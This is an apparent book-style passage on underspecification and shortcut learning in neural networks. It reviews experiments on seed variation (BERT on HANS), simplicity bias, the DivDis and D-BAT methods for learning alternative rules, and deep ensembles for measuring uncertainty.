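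The evidence from the second pipeline, which classifies skin conditions, is weaker. Accuracy within some skin types varied more across 10 copies than overall accuracy did. But when D'Amour and colleagues compared four skin types with random groupings of the same sizes, accuracy varied more than expected by chance in only one (p = 0.03). One such result in four tests is weak evidence, and they call the analysis exploratory.

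A third pipeline predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks, five seeds for each of three recurrent designs, on a dataset covering about 700,000 patients. The networks scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that rewards finding true cases without raising false alarms. Hospitals tend to run routine blood tests in the morning and extra tests on patients who need closer monitoring, so a network can partly predict illness from when staff order a test. To check whether the networks relied on this, D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell and spread further apart. Two networks with the same design but different seeds also changed their decisions in largely different cases.

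These changes are not a perfect test of reliance on hospital routine, because kidney function varies over the day and the removed blood tests carry some medical information. But a network trained without the time stamps did just as well on the held-out records, which suggests underspecification rather than structural failure. The data allowed a rule that did not use the time stamps, but nothing in the pipeline favoured it. Unlike in the surgical-ink case, a developer may be able to rule out the unwanted behaviour without lowering the held-out score.

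Linear models can have this problem too. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic data, each using a different choice among closely correlated genetic variants. The models performed about equally well on British participants in a large health study, but their performance varied much more on participants whom the study classed as non-British. A model's rank in the first group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (0.135).

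### One hundred copies of BERT

The widest differences between runs come from language tasks. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text. The task, from the MNLI dataset, was to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies began with the same BERT weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

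Accuracy on held-out MNLI examples ranged only from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test designed to detect networks that rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence entails any other sentence made from the same words. This shortcut often works on ordinary text, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table gives accuracy on five kinds of sentence pair for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer and guessing would score 50 per cent.

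| What makes the shortcut fail | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swap places | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| A prepositional phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| A relative clause ("the banker who the tourists saw") | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| A passive verb | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Nearly every copy of BERT failed on passive sentences, so a researcher who trained only one copy would have judged BERT correctly on them. On the other four kinds of sentence in this category, the same researcher could have concluded either that BERT ignores word order or that it has some grasp of syntax, depending on the copy. The copies were reasonably consistent on the other five of HANS's six main categories.

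Unlike in the grammar task, no copy mastered the right rule, and even the best scores were only moderately above guessing. Still, the copies may fall into distinct groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work on the same 100 networks by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies that did relatively well on the word-overlap examples and the copies that failed lay in separate basins of the loss. These basins are low-loss regions of the weights with higher loss between them.

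Differences in pretraining also contribute to the spread. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch five times, with a different seed each time, and fine-tuned each version 20 times on MNLI. Held-out accuracy again stayed within about one percentage point, while HANS accuracy varied widely and depended on both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. The researchers also fine-tuned the five versions to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting networks scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent, but the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a similar range, from 0.31 to 0.55, across different types of model.

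### Noise and disagreement on single inputs

Equally good networks get different scores on a finite test set because they make mistakes on different examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimated how much of the spread in scores this explains, using 1,000 fine-tunings each of BERT-base and BERT-large on a paraphrase task. For BERT-base, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but would be an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of test examples. Sampling noise therefore accounts for about 93 per cent of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). For BERT-large, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the spread came from real differences in quality between the networks.

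Small differences in held-out accuracy may therefore be sampling noise. The HANS scores, which range from 0 to 66 per cent on the same sentences, are far too spread out for that. The real differences between the BERT-large runs are not due to underspecification, because they show up on ordinary test data, where a developer who tested several runs could find the bad ones and discard them.

Average scores can also hide disagreement about particular inputs. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, measured this in empirical Rashomon sets, which count only trained networks within the tolerance. If $R$ is such a set and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the test inputs, its ambiguity is

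$$\mathrm{Amb}(R)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } f,g\in R \text{ have } f(x_i)\neq g(x_i)\big]$$

Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least two networks in a pool disagree. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in 10 categories. The networks averaged about 86 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of no more than half a percentage point, but ambiguity reached about 50 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST, an easier set of clothing images, ambiguity was usually below 20 per cent.

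An input counts as ambiguous if even one network in 100 dissents, so two networks can disagree far less than half the time when ambiguity is 50 per cent. In the BERT results, two copies disagreed on an average of 6.9 per cent of held-out MNLI examples. Yet all 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and all were wrong on 526, which leaves 28 per cent on which some copies were right and others wrong. Which copy the developer happens to keep hardly affects overall accuracy, but it determines the answer for someone whose case falls in that 28 per cent.

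The number of networks with near-equal test scores is a poor guide to how much they disagree. Apicella and colleagues varied the starting weights, the data order and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) one at a time. On tabular datasets, changing the starting weights usually left fewer networks within the tolerance than changing the data order or dropout, but those networks disagreed more. When they gave the same answer, the input features that mattered most to it also tended to overlap less, according to methods that score each feature's importance. These scores are only suggestive, because different scoring methods often disagree about the same network.

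### Whether harder tasks and larger networks agree more

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggested making runs more alike by giving networks stronger built-in preferences or by training them on data that covers more kinds of sentence. The second suggestion fits a wider argument that more demanding tasks have fewer solutions. Huang and Rajan (2026) tested this argument in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They use "solution degeneracy" to mean the variation between networks that perform equally well on the same training task.

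They trained 50 recurrent networks on each of four tasks, which included remembering a value across a delay and tracking a position from a series of movements. Across all settings, they trained 3,400 networks. They compared the networks in three ways:

- **Weights:** the distance between two networks' internal connections, after matching up their units, since the numbering of units is arbitrary.
- **Dynamics:** how the networks' internal activity changed over time.
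- **Behaviour:** how much their responses varied on sequences twice as long as those in training, which is an out-of-distribution test.

Huang and Rajan made the tasks harder by adding inputs and outputs, lengthening the delay or requiring the network to track more things at once. Networks trained on harder tasks had more similar dynamics and behaved more similarly on the long sequences, but their weights were further apart. They suggest that solving a harder task requires more dimensions of the weights, which spreads the solutions out more. A difference in weights is therefore a poor sign that two networks have learned different rules.

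Huang and Rajan also varied the strength of feature learning, which is how much a network reshapes its internal features during training instead of relying on those it started with. With stronger feature learning, the networks had more similar dynamics but behaved less similarly on long sequences. One sentence of their article gives the opposite result for behaviour, but their figure and discussion both show divergence. They suspect that networks that adapt strongly to the training task become more sensitive to changes in the input.

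When the strength of feature learning was held fixed, wider networks were more alike in weights, dynamics and behaviour. Networks trained with penalties that favoured sparse or simple connections were also more alike. This is the best evidence here that size reduces variation, but it comes from small networks on laboratory tasks. Agreement on long sequences also does not show that the networks are right about them, because networks that all make the same mistake would count as perfectly consistent.

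Larger networks did not always vary less than smaller ones. In the ImageNet experiments, BiT varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelated images but more on images with changed contrast and on ObjectNet. This comparison probably understates BiT's variation, since all its copies started from one pretrained network, while each ResNet-50 started from scratch. BERT-large also varied more between fine-tunings than BERT-base did.

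Language models trained from scratch appear to vary less between seeds, at least in their average scores. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 10 seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was generally similar across seeds of the same size. Only two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, performed unusually poorly. Their training loss had spiked suddenly, so a developer would have noticed the problem without a stress test.

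Agreement on individual answers was only moderate. van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. At the end of training, $\kappa$ was about 0.5. If the models chose each of four options equally often, chance agreement would be 25 per cent, and a $\kappa$ of 0.5 would mean the same answer on 62.5 per cent of questions. Early in training, $\kappa$ was higher, at about 0.7, perhaps because the models all began with the same wrong answers. Later, each model became more consistent with its own final answers, while agreement between models stayed moderate.

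*PolyPythias* therefore suggests that the seed matters little to average performance, but it does not show that the models learned the same rules. Most of its benchmarks measure general ability and do not distinguish models that learned the intended rule from models that learned a shortcut. Its gender-bias tests came closer to doing so, and their results varied a lot. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this variation to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences between models. Their caution about bias scores is reasonable in general, but unreliable benchmarks do not easily explain why networks fine-tuned from the same BERT version tended to show similar gender associations in the pronoun experiment.

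### Similar outputs from different internal structure

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks grow more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text. Two networks' representations are more alike, in this sense, when the networks agree more on which inputs are close to each other and which are far apart.

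Even if the hypothesis is right, networks with similar representations could behave differently. The 100 copies of BERT began fine-tuning with identical pretrained weights, and therefore identical representations, but came to differ greatly from one another in how they treated swapped subjects and objects. Huang and Rajan's networks likewise became more similar in their dynamics while their behaviour on longer sequences diverged. Neither result contradicts the hypothesis, which concerns a broad trend across large models, but both show that a high similarity score does not establish that two networks follow the same rule on unfamiliar inputs.

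In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) doubt that better performance brings better internal structure. They compared small networks that each produced a single image. Some came from an evolutionary search in which people repeatedly picked images they found interesting, and others were trained by gradient descent to reproduce the same images. The researchers could draw each unit's activity as an image, which showed how every network built its picture. The two kinds of network produced matching images but had very different internal structures.

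"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning: The Fractured Entangled Representation Hypothesis" describes the networks trained by gradient descent as having a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one idea in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means that parts that should be independent affect each other. Suppose two networks draw the same symmetrical face. One uses a single component for both eyes, while the other draws each eye separately with components that also affect the mouth. Making both eyes larger takes one change in the first network but several in the second, where the mouth may move as well.

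Kumar and colleagues infer from this that fractured entangled representations could make it harder for large models to generalise, produce new ideas and keep learning after the original training. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the concern in causal terms. Two representations can be equivalent on observed data yet give different predictions of what happens when someone intervenes to change one of the causes. The problem resembles underspecification, except that the hidden difference lies inside the network and may matter only when someone changes the network or trains it further.

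The image networks are good evidence that equal outputs do not guarantee equal internal structure, but weak evidence about large models. Each network produced a single picture, whereas a language model has to handle a vast range of inputs, which may force it to reuse components. The order of learning may also explain some of the difference between the evolved networks and those trained by gradient descent. The evolved networks produced a long series of different images before reaching the final one, while the others were trained on that image from the start. A stronger test would compare how quickly large models with equal scores but different internal structure learn something new.

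## Learning several rules from ambiguous images and choosing between them later

Suppose every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A network can classify these photographs perfectly by looking at the animal or by looking at the background, and testing it on held-out photographs from the same source will not show which it does. The two rules give different answers only when the animal and background are mismatched, as in a photograph of a cow in the desert. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses this example to introduce a method that learns both rules and postpones the choice between them. Comparing runs with different random seeds exposed the problem in the BERT experiments, but it may not do so here, because every run may learn the background rule.

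### Why runs tend to choose the easier rule

If the people who collected the photographs wanted to identify animals, the background rule is a shortcut, meaning that it works on the training distribution but is not the intended rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects examples from across the field. Networks that recognise cows on grass can fail on cows at the beach, and a network can label a green hillside with no animals on it "herd of grazing sheep".

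The photographs alone don't determine whether the animal rule or the background rule is correct. Someone who wanted to sort pictures by landscape could use the same training set, divided into the same two groups.

Which rule is easier to learn depends partly on the network. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters across the whole image.

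In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) ran a controlled version of the cow-and-camel problem. Each of their images stacked a handwritten digit on a small colour photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck. The digit is the easier feature, like the background, and the photograph is the harder one, like the animal.

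They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these pairs, and all four reached 100 per cent accuracy. Then they replaced one half of each image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the digits scrambled the networks' outputs, but replacing the photographs left them almost unchanged, so the networks had ignored the photographs. The networks were capable of using the photographs, since one of the four designs reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when it had to classify the cars and trucks on their own.

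Shah and colleagues found an extreme case of simplicity bias in their artificial datasets. They call a feature simpler if a boundary with fewer straight pieces can separate the classes as well as that feature allows. In one dataset, the simplest feature could give only 95 per cent accuracy, while each of the more complex ones could give 100. The networks still relied on the simplest feature and scored about 95 per cent on new examples from the same source. When the researchers removed that feature, networks trained on the rest scored 100 per cent. The bias therefore lowered even in-distribution accuracy, which it cannot do when the simple and complex rules are both perfectly accurate.

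How far this carries over to ordinary photographs is less certain. Shah and colleagues call their wider claims a conjecture. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the early evidence came from partly artificial images because "feature" had no general definition. They define the term and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much smaller than the networks people use on photographs.

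### Why networks need a bias towards simple rules

Simplicity bias is also a leading explanation of why deep networks generalise. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. The inputs have $2^7=128$ possible combinations. If a network trains on 64 of these combinations, there are $2^{64}$ ways to label the other 64, or about 18 billion billion, and all of them fit the training data. A learner that picked one of these labellings at random would do no better than guessing on the combinations it hadn't seen.

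Most of these functions are complex, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. But the probability that a network with random weights computes a particular function $f$ falls at about the same rate:

$$P(f)\propto 2^{-K(f)}$$

The bias towards each simple function therefore offsets the much larger number of complex ones. The journal version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), describes the two effects as cancelling exactly.

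To test whether the bias matters, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. These networks still fitted the training data perfectly, but they generalised much worse when the target function was simple, even though their bias still made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. When the target was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. Widening the range of starting weights also hurt generalisation on two standard image datasets, although the researchers could not calculate all the relevant probabilities there.

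This does not contradict Shah and colleagues. "Animal" and "background" are both simple compared with almost all the rules that fit the photographs. The bias toward simple rules excludes absurd alternatives, such as a rule that works on the training photographs and labels all others at random. Without that bias, training would be unlikely to produce either sensible rule. But the bias also chooses between the two sensible rules, and simplicity is not evidence of which one people intended.

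How much simplicity is best also depends on the task. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for better activation functions, which each unit applies to its input. On image tasks they found functions nearly identical to the usual ones, which suggests that the usual bias towards simplicity is close to the best available. On several other tasks they found functions that favoured more complex rules and performed better. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that when engineers have failed for decades to solve a problem, a simple solution is probably a shortcut, and it uses a deliberately weak network to detect such shortcuts. If a network too weak to recognise animals can separate the cows from the camels, the photographs probably contain an easier clue.

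### Training two heads to give independent answers

DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, keeps the simplicity bias but trains a single network to learn more than one rule. The network has a shared body, which turns a photograph into features, and several output heads, each of which gives its own answer. The method also needs a second set of photographs, from the place where the network will be used. These need no labels, but some must show an animal against a background other than its usual one.

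Every head has to classify the labelled photographs correctly. On the unlabelled photographs, a penalty discourages the heads from giving answers that depend on one another. The full loss is

$$\sum_i C_i+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}I_{ij}+\lambda_2\sum_i R_i$$

where $C_i$ is the cross-entropy of head $i$ on the labelled photographs, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the other two terms. $I_{ij}$ is the mutual information between the answers of heads $i$ and $j$ on the unlabelled photographs, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. For the first two heads it is

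$$I_{12}=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of unlabelled photographs on which the first head answers $a$ and the second answers $b$, while $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the shares for each head separately. Suppose that each head is always certain and answers "cow" on half of the photographs. If the heads always agree, the penalty is

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{1/4}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{1/4}=\ln 2\approx 0.69$$

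in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The table compares this with two other cases.

| Answers of the two heads | Both "cow" | "Cow", "camel" | "Camel", "cow" | Both "camel" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Independent | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Always opposite | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.69 |

If the unlabelled photographs contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, a head that uses the animal and a head that uses the background give independent answers, so their penalty is zero. Lee and colleagues chose independence over disagreement because two heads that always disagree may be using the same feature. For example, two heads could both use the background but give opposite answers, and they would disagree on every unlabelled photograph without either having learned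 about animals.

A head could also avoid the penalty by answering "cow" on every unlabelled photograph, because a constant answer carries no information about the other head's answers. The third term, $R_i$, discourages this by comparing the share of each answer with an expected share, such as the share in the training set. If the expected share is one half, this term would be 0.69 nats for the constant head.

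In a small test with points on a plane, the two heads learned similar rules at first. After about 100 steps the rules began to differ, and the heads ended up using different features.

### Choosing a head

Once the heads have learned different rules, the way to choose between them that needs the fewest labels is to rank the unlabelled photographs by how much the heads disagree, ask a person to label the top few, and keep the head that gets the most right. In the ideal case, a single photograph of a cow in a desert is enough, because the heads disagree about it and one must be wrong.

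Labelling randomly chosen photographs takes more work, since the heads agree on many of them. Lee and colleagues prove that it is enough to label

$$m=\frac{2(\ln 2N-\ln\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

photographs to find the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best two heads. If the animal head makes no mistakes and the background head is wrong half the time, 36 random labels guarantee the right choice with 95 per cent probability.

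A person may be able to choose a head without any new labels. For the stacked digits and photographs, Lee and colleagues drew heat maps of the image regions that influenced each head. One head responded to the digit and the other to the photograph, so a person who knew which half mattered could pick the right head by looking at the heat maps for a training image.

### How well it works

Lee and colleagues made real datasets fully ambiguous by removing every training example that contradicted the shortcut. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto landscapes, this left only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. They also made four tasks from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and one from MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset used in the BERT experiments.

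The table shows worst-group accuracy, the percentage a network gets right on the combination of label and misleading feature it handles worst. Group DRO, an existing method, concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. DivDis used two heads, with up to 16 labels to choose between them. Guessing would score 50 per cent on the image tasks and 33 per cent on the sentences.

| Intended label / misleading feature | Standard training | Group DRO | DivDis |
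|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird / landscape | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| Open mouth / lipstick | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| Attractiveness / smile | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| Wavy hair / high cheekbones | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| Heavy make-up / big lips | 23.0 | 21.7 | 73.5 |
| Sentence relation / negation words | 22.8 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

Standard training scored far below chance on the bird task because a network that classifies birds by the landscape gets waterbirds on land wrong. DivDis did much better than standard training on most tasks but worse on wavy hair.

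The comparison also favours DivDis because it had unlabelled images from the test conditions and a few labels that the other two methods did not use. Lee and colleagues therefore also made fairer comparisons. In one, they trained two separate networks without the penalty and used labels to choose between them. Worst-group accuracy on the birds was only 36.0 per cent, so most of the gain came from training the heads to differ. DivDis with 4 labelled test images also beat two methods that adapted a network using 128.

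DivDis has a less clear advantage when the training set contains some counterexamples. On the original CelebA task, it reached 55.0 per cent, compared with 81.1 for JTT, a method that gives extra weight to examples a first network gets wrong. But that JTT score depended on tuning its settings with labels for the misleading feature. When the tuning used only average accuracy, JTT fell to 40.6 per cent and DivDis stayed at 55.0. DivDis therefore seems most useful when developers have few or no counterexamples and do not know which groups to check.

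### A second network that contradicts the first

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains separate networks one after another, because training them together proved unstable. The first network trains normally and will probably learn the background. The second has to fit the same labels while contradicting the first on unlabelled photographs, with a penalty for each photograph of

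$$-\ln\left(p_1(\text{cow})\,p_2(\text{camel})+p_1(\text{camel})\,p_2(\text{cow})\right)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two networks' probabilities. If the first network is certain of "cow", the penalty is zero when the second is certain of "camel", and it grows without limit as the second also becomes certain of "cow". On stacked digits and photographs, D-BAT raised accuracy from 50.0 to 73.3 per cent. When the unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other objects instead of cars and trucks, it reached only 58.0. On tumour images from a hospital absent from the training data, accuracy rose from 80.3 to 93.1 per cent with unlabelled images from that hospital, and to 88.8 with images from a different one. The gain on a dataset of household objects was less than one percentage point.

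### What disagreement cannot supply

The two methods work best with different unlabelled photographs. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of photographs by its spurious ratio, the share of them on which the misleading rule gives the right answer. If every unlabelled cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, the ratio is 1, and no penalty can separate the two rules.

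D-BAT does best at a ratio of 0, where every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass. The animal rule then contradicts the background rule on every photograph, which D-BAT rewards. DivDis, however, penalises complete opposition as heavily as complete agreement. A ratio of 0.5 suits DivDis because the animal and the background are independent, but at that ratio D-BAT pushes the second network to call even a cow on grass a camel. On the stacked images, moving away from a method's best ratio lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. A developer cannot calculate the ratio without the correct labels, although an estimate might help in choosing between the methods.

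Unlabelled photographs can also introduce a new shortcut. If they all came from a different camera, for instance, a second network could use the background on the training photographs and reverse its answers whenever it detected the other camera. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the training and unlabelled photographs apart is easier than learning another feature.

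A more basic difficulty is that a set of different rules may not include a good one. Benoit and colleagues prove that for $n$ unlabelled photographs there can be $2n-1$ rules that fit the training data and agree with each other on at most half of those photographs, yet are all no better than guessing. In practice two heads are often enough, and Benoit and colleagues find that this is because the network's biases also shape the second rule. Pagliardini and colleagues likewise describe their aim as finding the best rule among the few simplest, rather than the most complex one. So although both methods are meant to overcome simplicity bias by passing over the easiest rule, they rely on that bias to make the next rule sensible.

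The choice of network therefore matters a great deal. Benoit and colleagues tried both methods on networks with a range of designs and pretraining, and found that the second-best choice scored 10 to 20 percentage points below the best. No choice was best on both datasets they tested, and ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of which would do best. The best network can also depend on the unlabelled images. In a test they built to show this, a simple fully connected network scored 89.2 per cent with D-BAT and a convolutional network scored 56.7 per cent. With the same training data but different unlabelled images, they scored 55.4 and 77.0 per cent.

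Learning more rules did not make up for a poor choice of network. On the fully ambiguous bird images, going from two rules to five left D-BAT at 57.1 per cent and DivDis at about 50, even though Benoit and colleagues always used the best rule's score. DivDis did worse with 64 heads than with a few.

More heads can still help when the images contain more than two usable features. Lee and colleagues made images from a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object, each of which was enough to predict the label. Going from two heads to four raised the best accuracy on house numbers from 66.5 to 75.1 per cent. But accuracy on the photograph, the hardest part, rose only from 51.5 to 53.4 per cent, barely above guessing. A network trained to use the photograph could reach 68.7 per cent. If the intended rule is the hardest of several, the heads may never learn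 it, in which case labelling more images afterwards cannot select it.

### Asking which concept was meant

DivDis implements part of a broader proposal that a system should notice when several concepts fit its training data and ask people which one they meant. In 2016, Jessica Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, named the first part inductive ambiguity identification. The goal is a system that detects when its training data don't settle how to classify an input, and alerts people. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, uses the term concept extrapolation for the wider task of extending a concept to situations where features that used to occur together no longer do. A system that had seen cows only on grass would have to work out what "cow" could mean in a desert, and then choose a meaning safely or ask.

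In principle, a system can choose between rules by asking only a few questions. Suppose it has $k$ candidate rules, one of which is right, and asks for a label whenever the remaining rules disagree about a photograph. Each answer eliminates at least one rule, so the system needs at most $k-1$ answers. It needs only one to choose between the animal and background rules. This guarantee would be useless for all $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data in the experiment by Mingard and colleagues. The system therefore still needs a way to find a short list of candidates that contains the intended rule.

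The experiments demonstrate parts of this under favourable conditions. On the stacked digits and photographs, DivDis needed only one label, on an image about which its heads disagreed, to select the better head. The best evidence on noticing a conflict comes from D-BAT. Pagliardini and colleagues trained groups of four networks on five categories of object and tested them on images of unfamiliar things. Ordinary groups often gave their answer a probability above 0.9, while D-BAT groups gave most of theirs a probability below 0.7. That makes unfamiliar inputs easier to flag, but a person cannot tell from low confidence which two concepts are in conflict.

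A person using DivDis labels a photograph, which conveys less than explaining the concept they have in mind. If they label a desert cow "cow", the label rules out the background, but the concept could still be cows or all animals with horns. DivDis also does not determine whether a task is ambiguous enough to need these extra labels. In these experiments, researchers set the number of heads and labels in advance, usually on data they knew to be ambiguous.

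The closest test to a real application used chest X-rays. Many of the images that show a collapsed lung also show a drain, which doctors insert to treat it, so a network can detect the drain instead of the disease. Lee and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), for which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737 on patients without a drain, who matter most because they may still need a diagnosis. On patients with a drain, it fell slightly, from 0.904 to 0.902. The small gain required knowing about the ambiguity in advance, because the researchers had selected the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain.

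## Averaging several networks to measure uncertainty

DivDis learns two rules so that a person can choose between them. When nobody can supply a label, one can instead average the predictions of every rule that fits the data, weighting each by its posterior probability. If training settles on one rule where several fit, averaging should reduce the damage from a wrong choice and show for which inputs the rules give different predictions.

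### Predicting with every rule that fits

Suppose the animal rule and the background rule each have a posterior probability of one half. For a photograph of a cow on sand, the animal rule gives "cow" a probability of 1 and the background rule gives it 0. The average is 0.5, whereas either rule alone would give a prediction with no uncertainty. If someone then labels the photograph "cow", the background rule no longer fits the data, so its posterior falls to zero and the average equals the animal rule's prediction.

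A network has a continuous range of weight settings instead of two rules, so the average becomes an integral:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

Here $p(y\mid x,w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to answer $y$ for input $x$, and $p(w\mid D)$ is the posterior probability of those weights given the training data $D$. Averaging predictions in this way is called Bayesian model averaging. As with the grammars earlier, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood, which measures how well the weights fit the data, multiplied by a prior. The prior for each weight is usually a bell curve centred on zero.

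Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, treat ordinary training as a crude Bayesian average that puts all the posterior on one setting of the weights. This does little harm if every likely setting makes the same predictions. But the data usually leave a large network underspecified, so the settings that fit make different predictions, and averaging should help most in that case. Wilson and Izmailov attribute the overconfidence of neural networks to keeping only one setting. They also point out that the average assumes one hypothesis is right and we don't yet know which, not that the truth is a blend of hypotheses.

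Nobody can calculate the integral exactly for a network of practical size. A rough substitute is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in 2017. It consists of $M$ networks trained separately from different random starting weights, and its prediction is their average:

$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,w_m)$$

Ensembles commonly have five members. Their predictions are averaged with equal weight, so a rule's influence depends on how often training finds it, which may differ from its posterior probability. Wilson and Izmailov still consider the result a good approximation to the Bayesian average, because a few networks that behave differently contribute more to that average than many similar ones. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that the ensemble computes the Bayesian average exactly under empirical Bayes, in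 which the data determine the prior as well as the posterior. The ensemble's predictions are the same under either interpretation, so in practice it matters more whether its members cover the rules that fit the data.

### Separate runs and samples around one run

Training several networks takes a lot of compute, so many methods train one and then generate variants of it. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested whether such variants can replace separately trained networks. They moved a trained network's weights in random directions, switched off random units, and drew new weights from two kinds of Gaussian distribution fitted to the weights from the last steps of training. They compared these variants with networks trained from new starting weights.

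The variants could make similar predictions to the original network even when their weights were far from its weights, while separately trained networks of similar accuracy disagreed much more. The researchers also took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's categories. On a measure of disagreement that is zero when all networks give identical probabilities, separately trained networks scored 0.384, while sets of networks taken from a single run scored between 0.034 and 0.155, depending on the method.

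Wilson and Izmailov compared two ways of approximating the Bayesian average on a small curve-fitting problem where they could calculate it almost exactly. One was an ensemble of 50 networks, and the other was a standard approximation that describes the posterior around a single solution. In the gaps between clusters of data points, where many curves fit, the ensemble was about as uncertain as the near-exact average, but the standard approximation was far too confident. Adding networks to the ensemble quickly brought it closer to the near-exact average, while drawing more samples from the standard approximation barely helped.

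### Telling conflict from plain uncertainty

An average of 0.5 can arise in two ways. One member may favour "cow" and the other "camel", or both may be unsure. Entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, can separate the two cases:

$$H[\bar p]=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H[p_m]+I,\qquad H[p]=-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$$

The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the mean entropy of the members' predictions plus their disagreement, $I$. This $I$ is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member, which is how much knowing the member would reveal about the answer. It applies to a single input, whereas the DivDis penalty compares two heads across many photographs. The table shows the calculation in nats for two members.

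| Probability of "cow" from each member | Average | Entropy of average | Mean entropy of members | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
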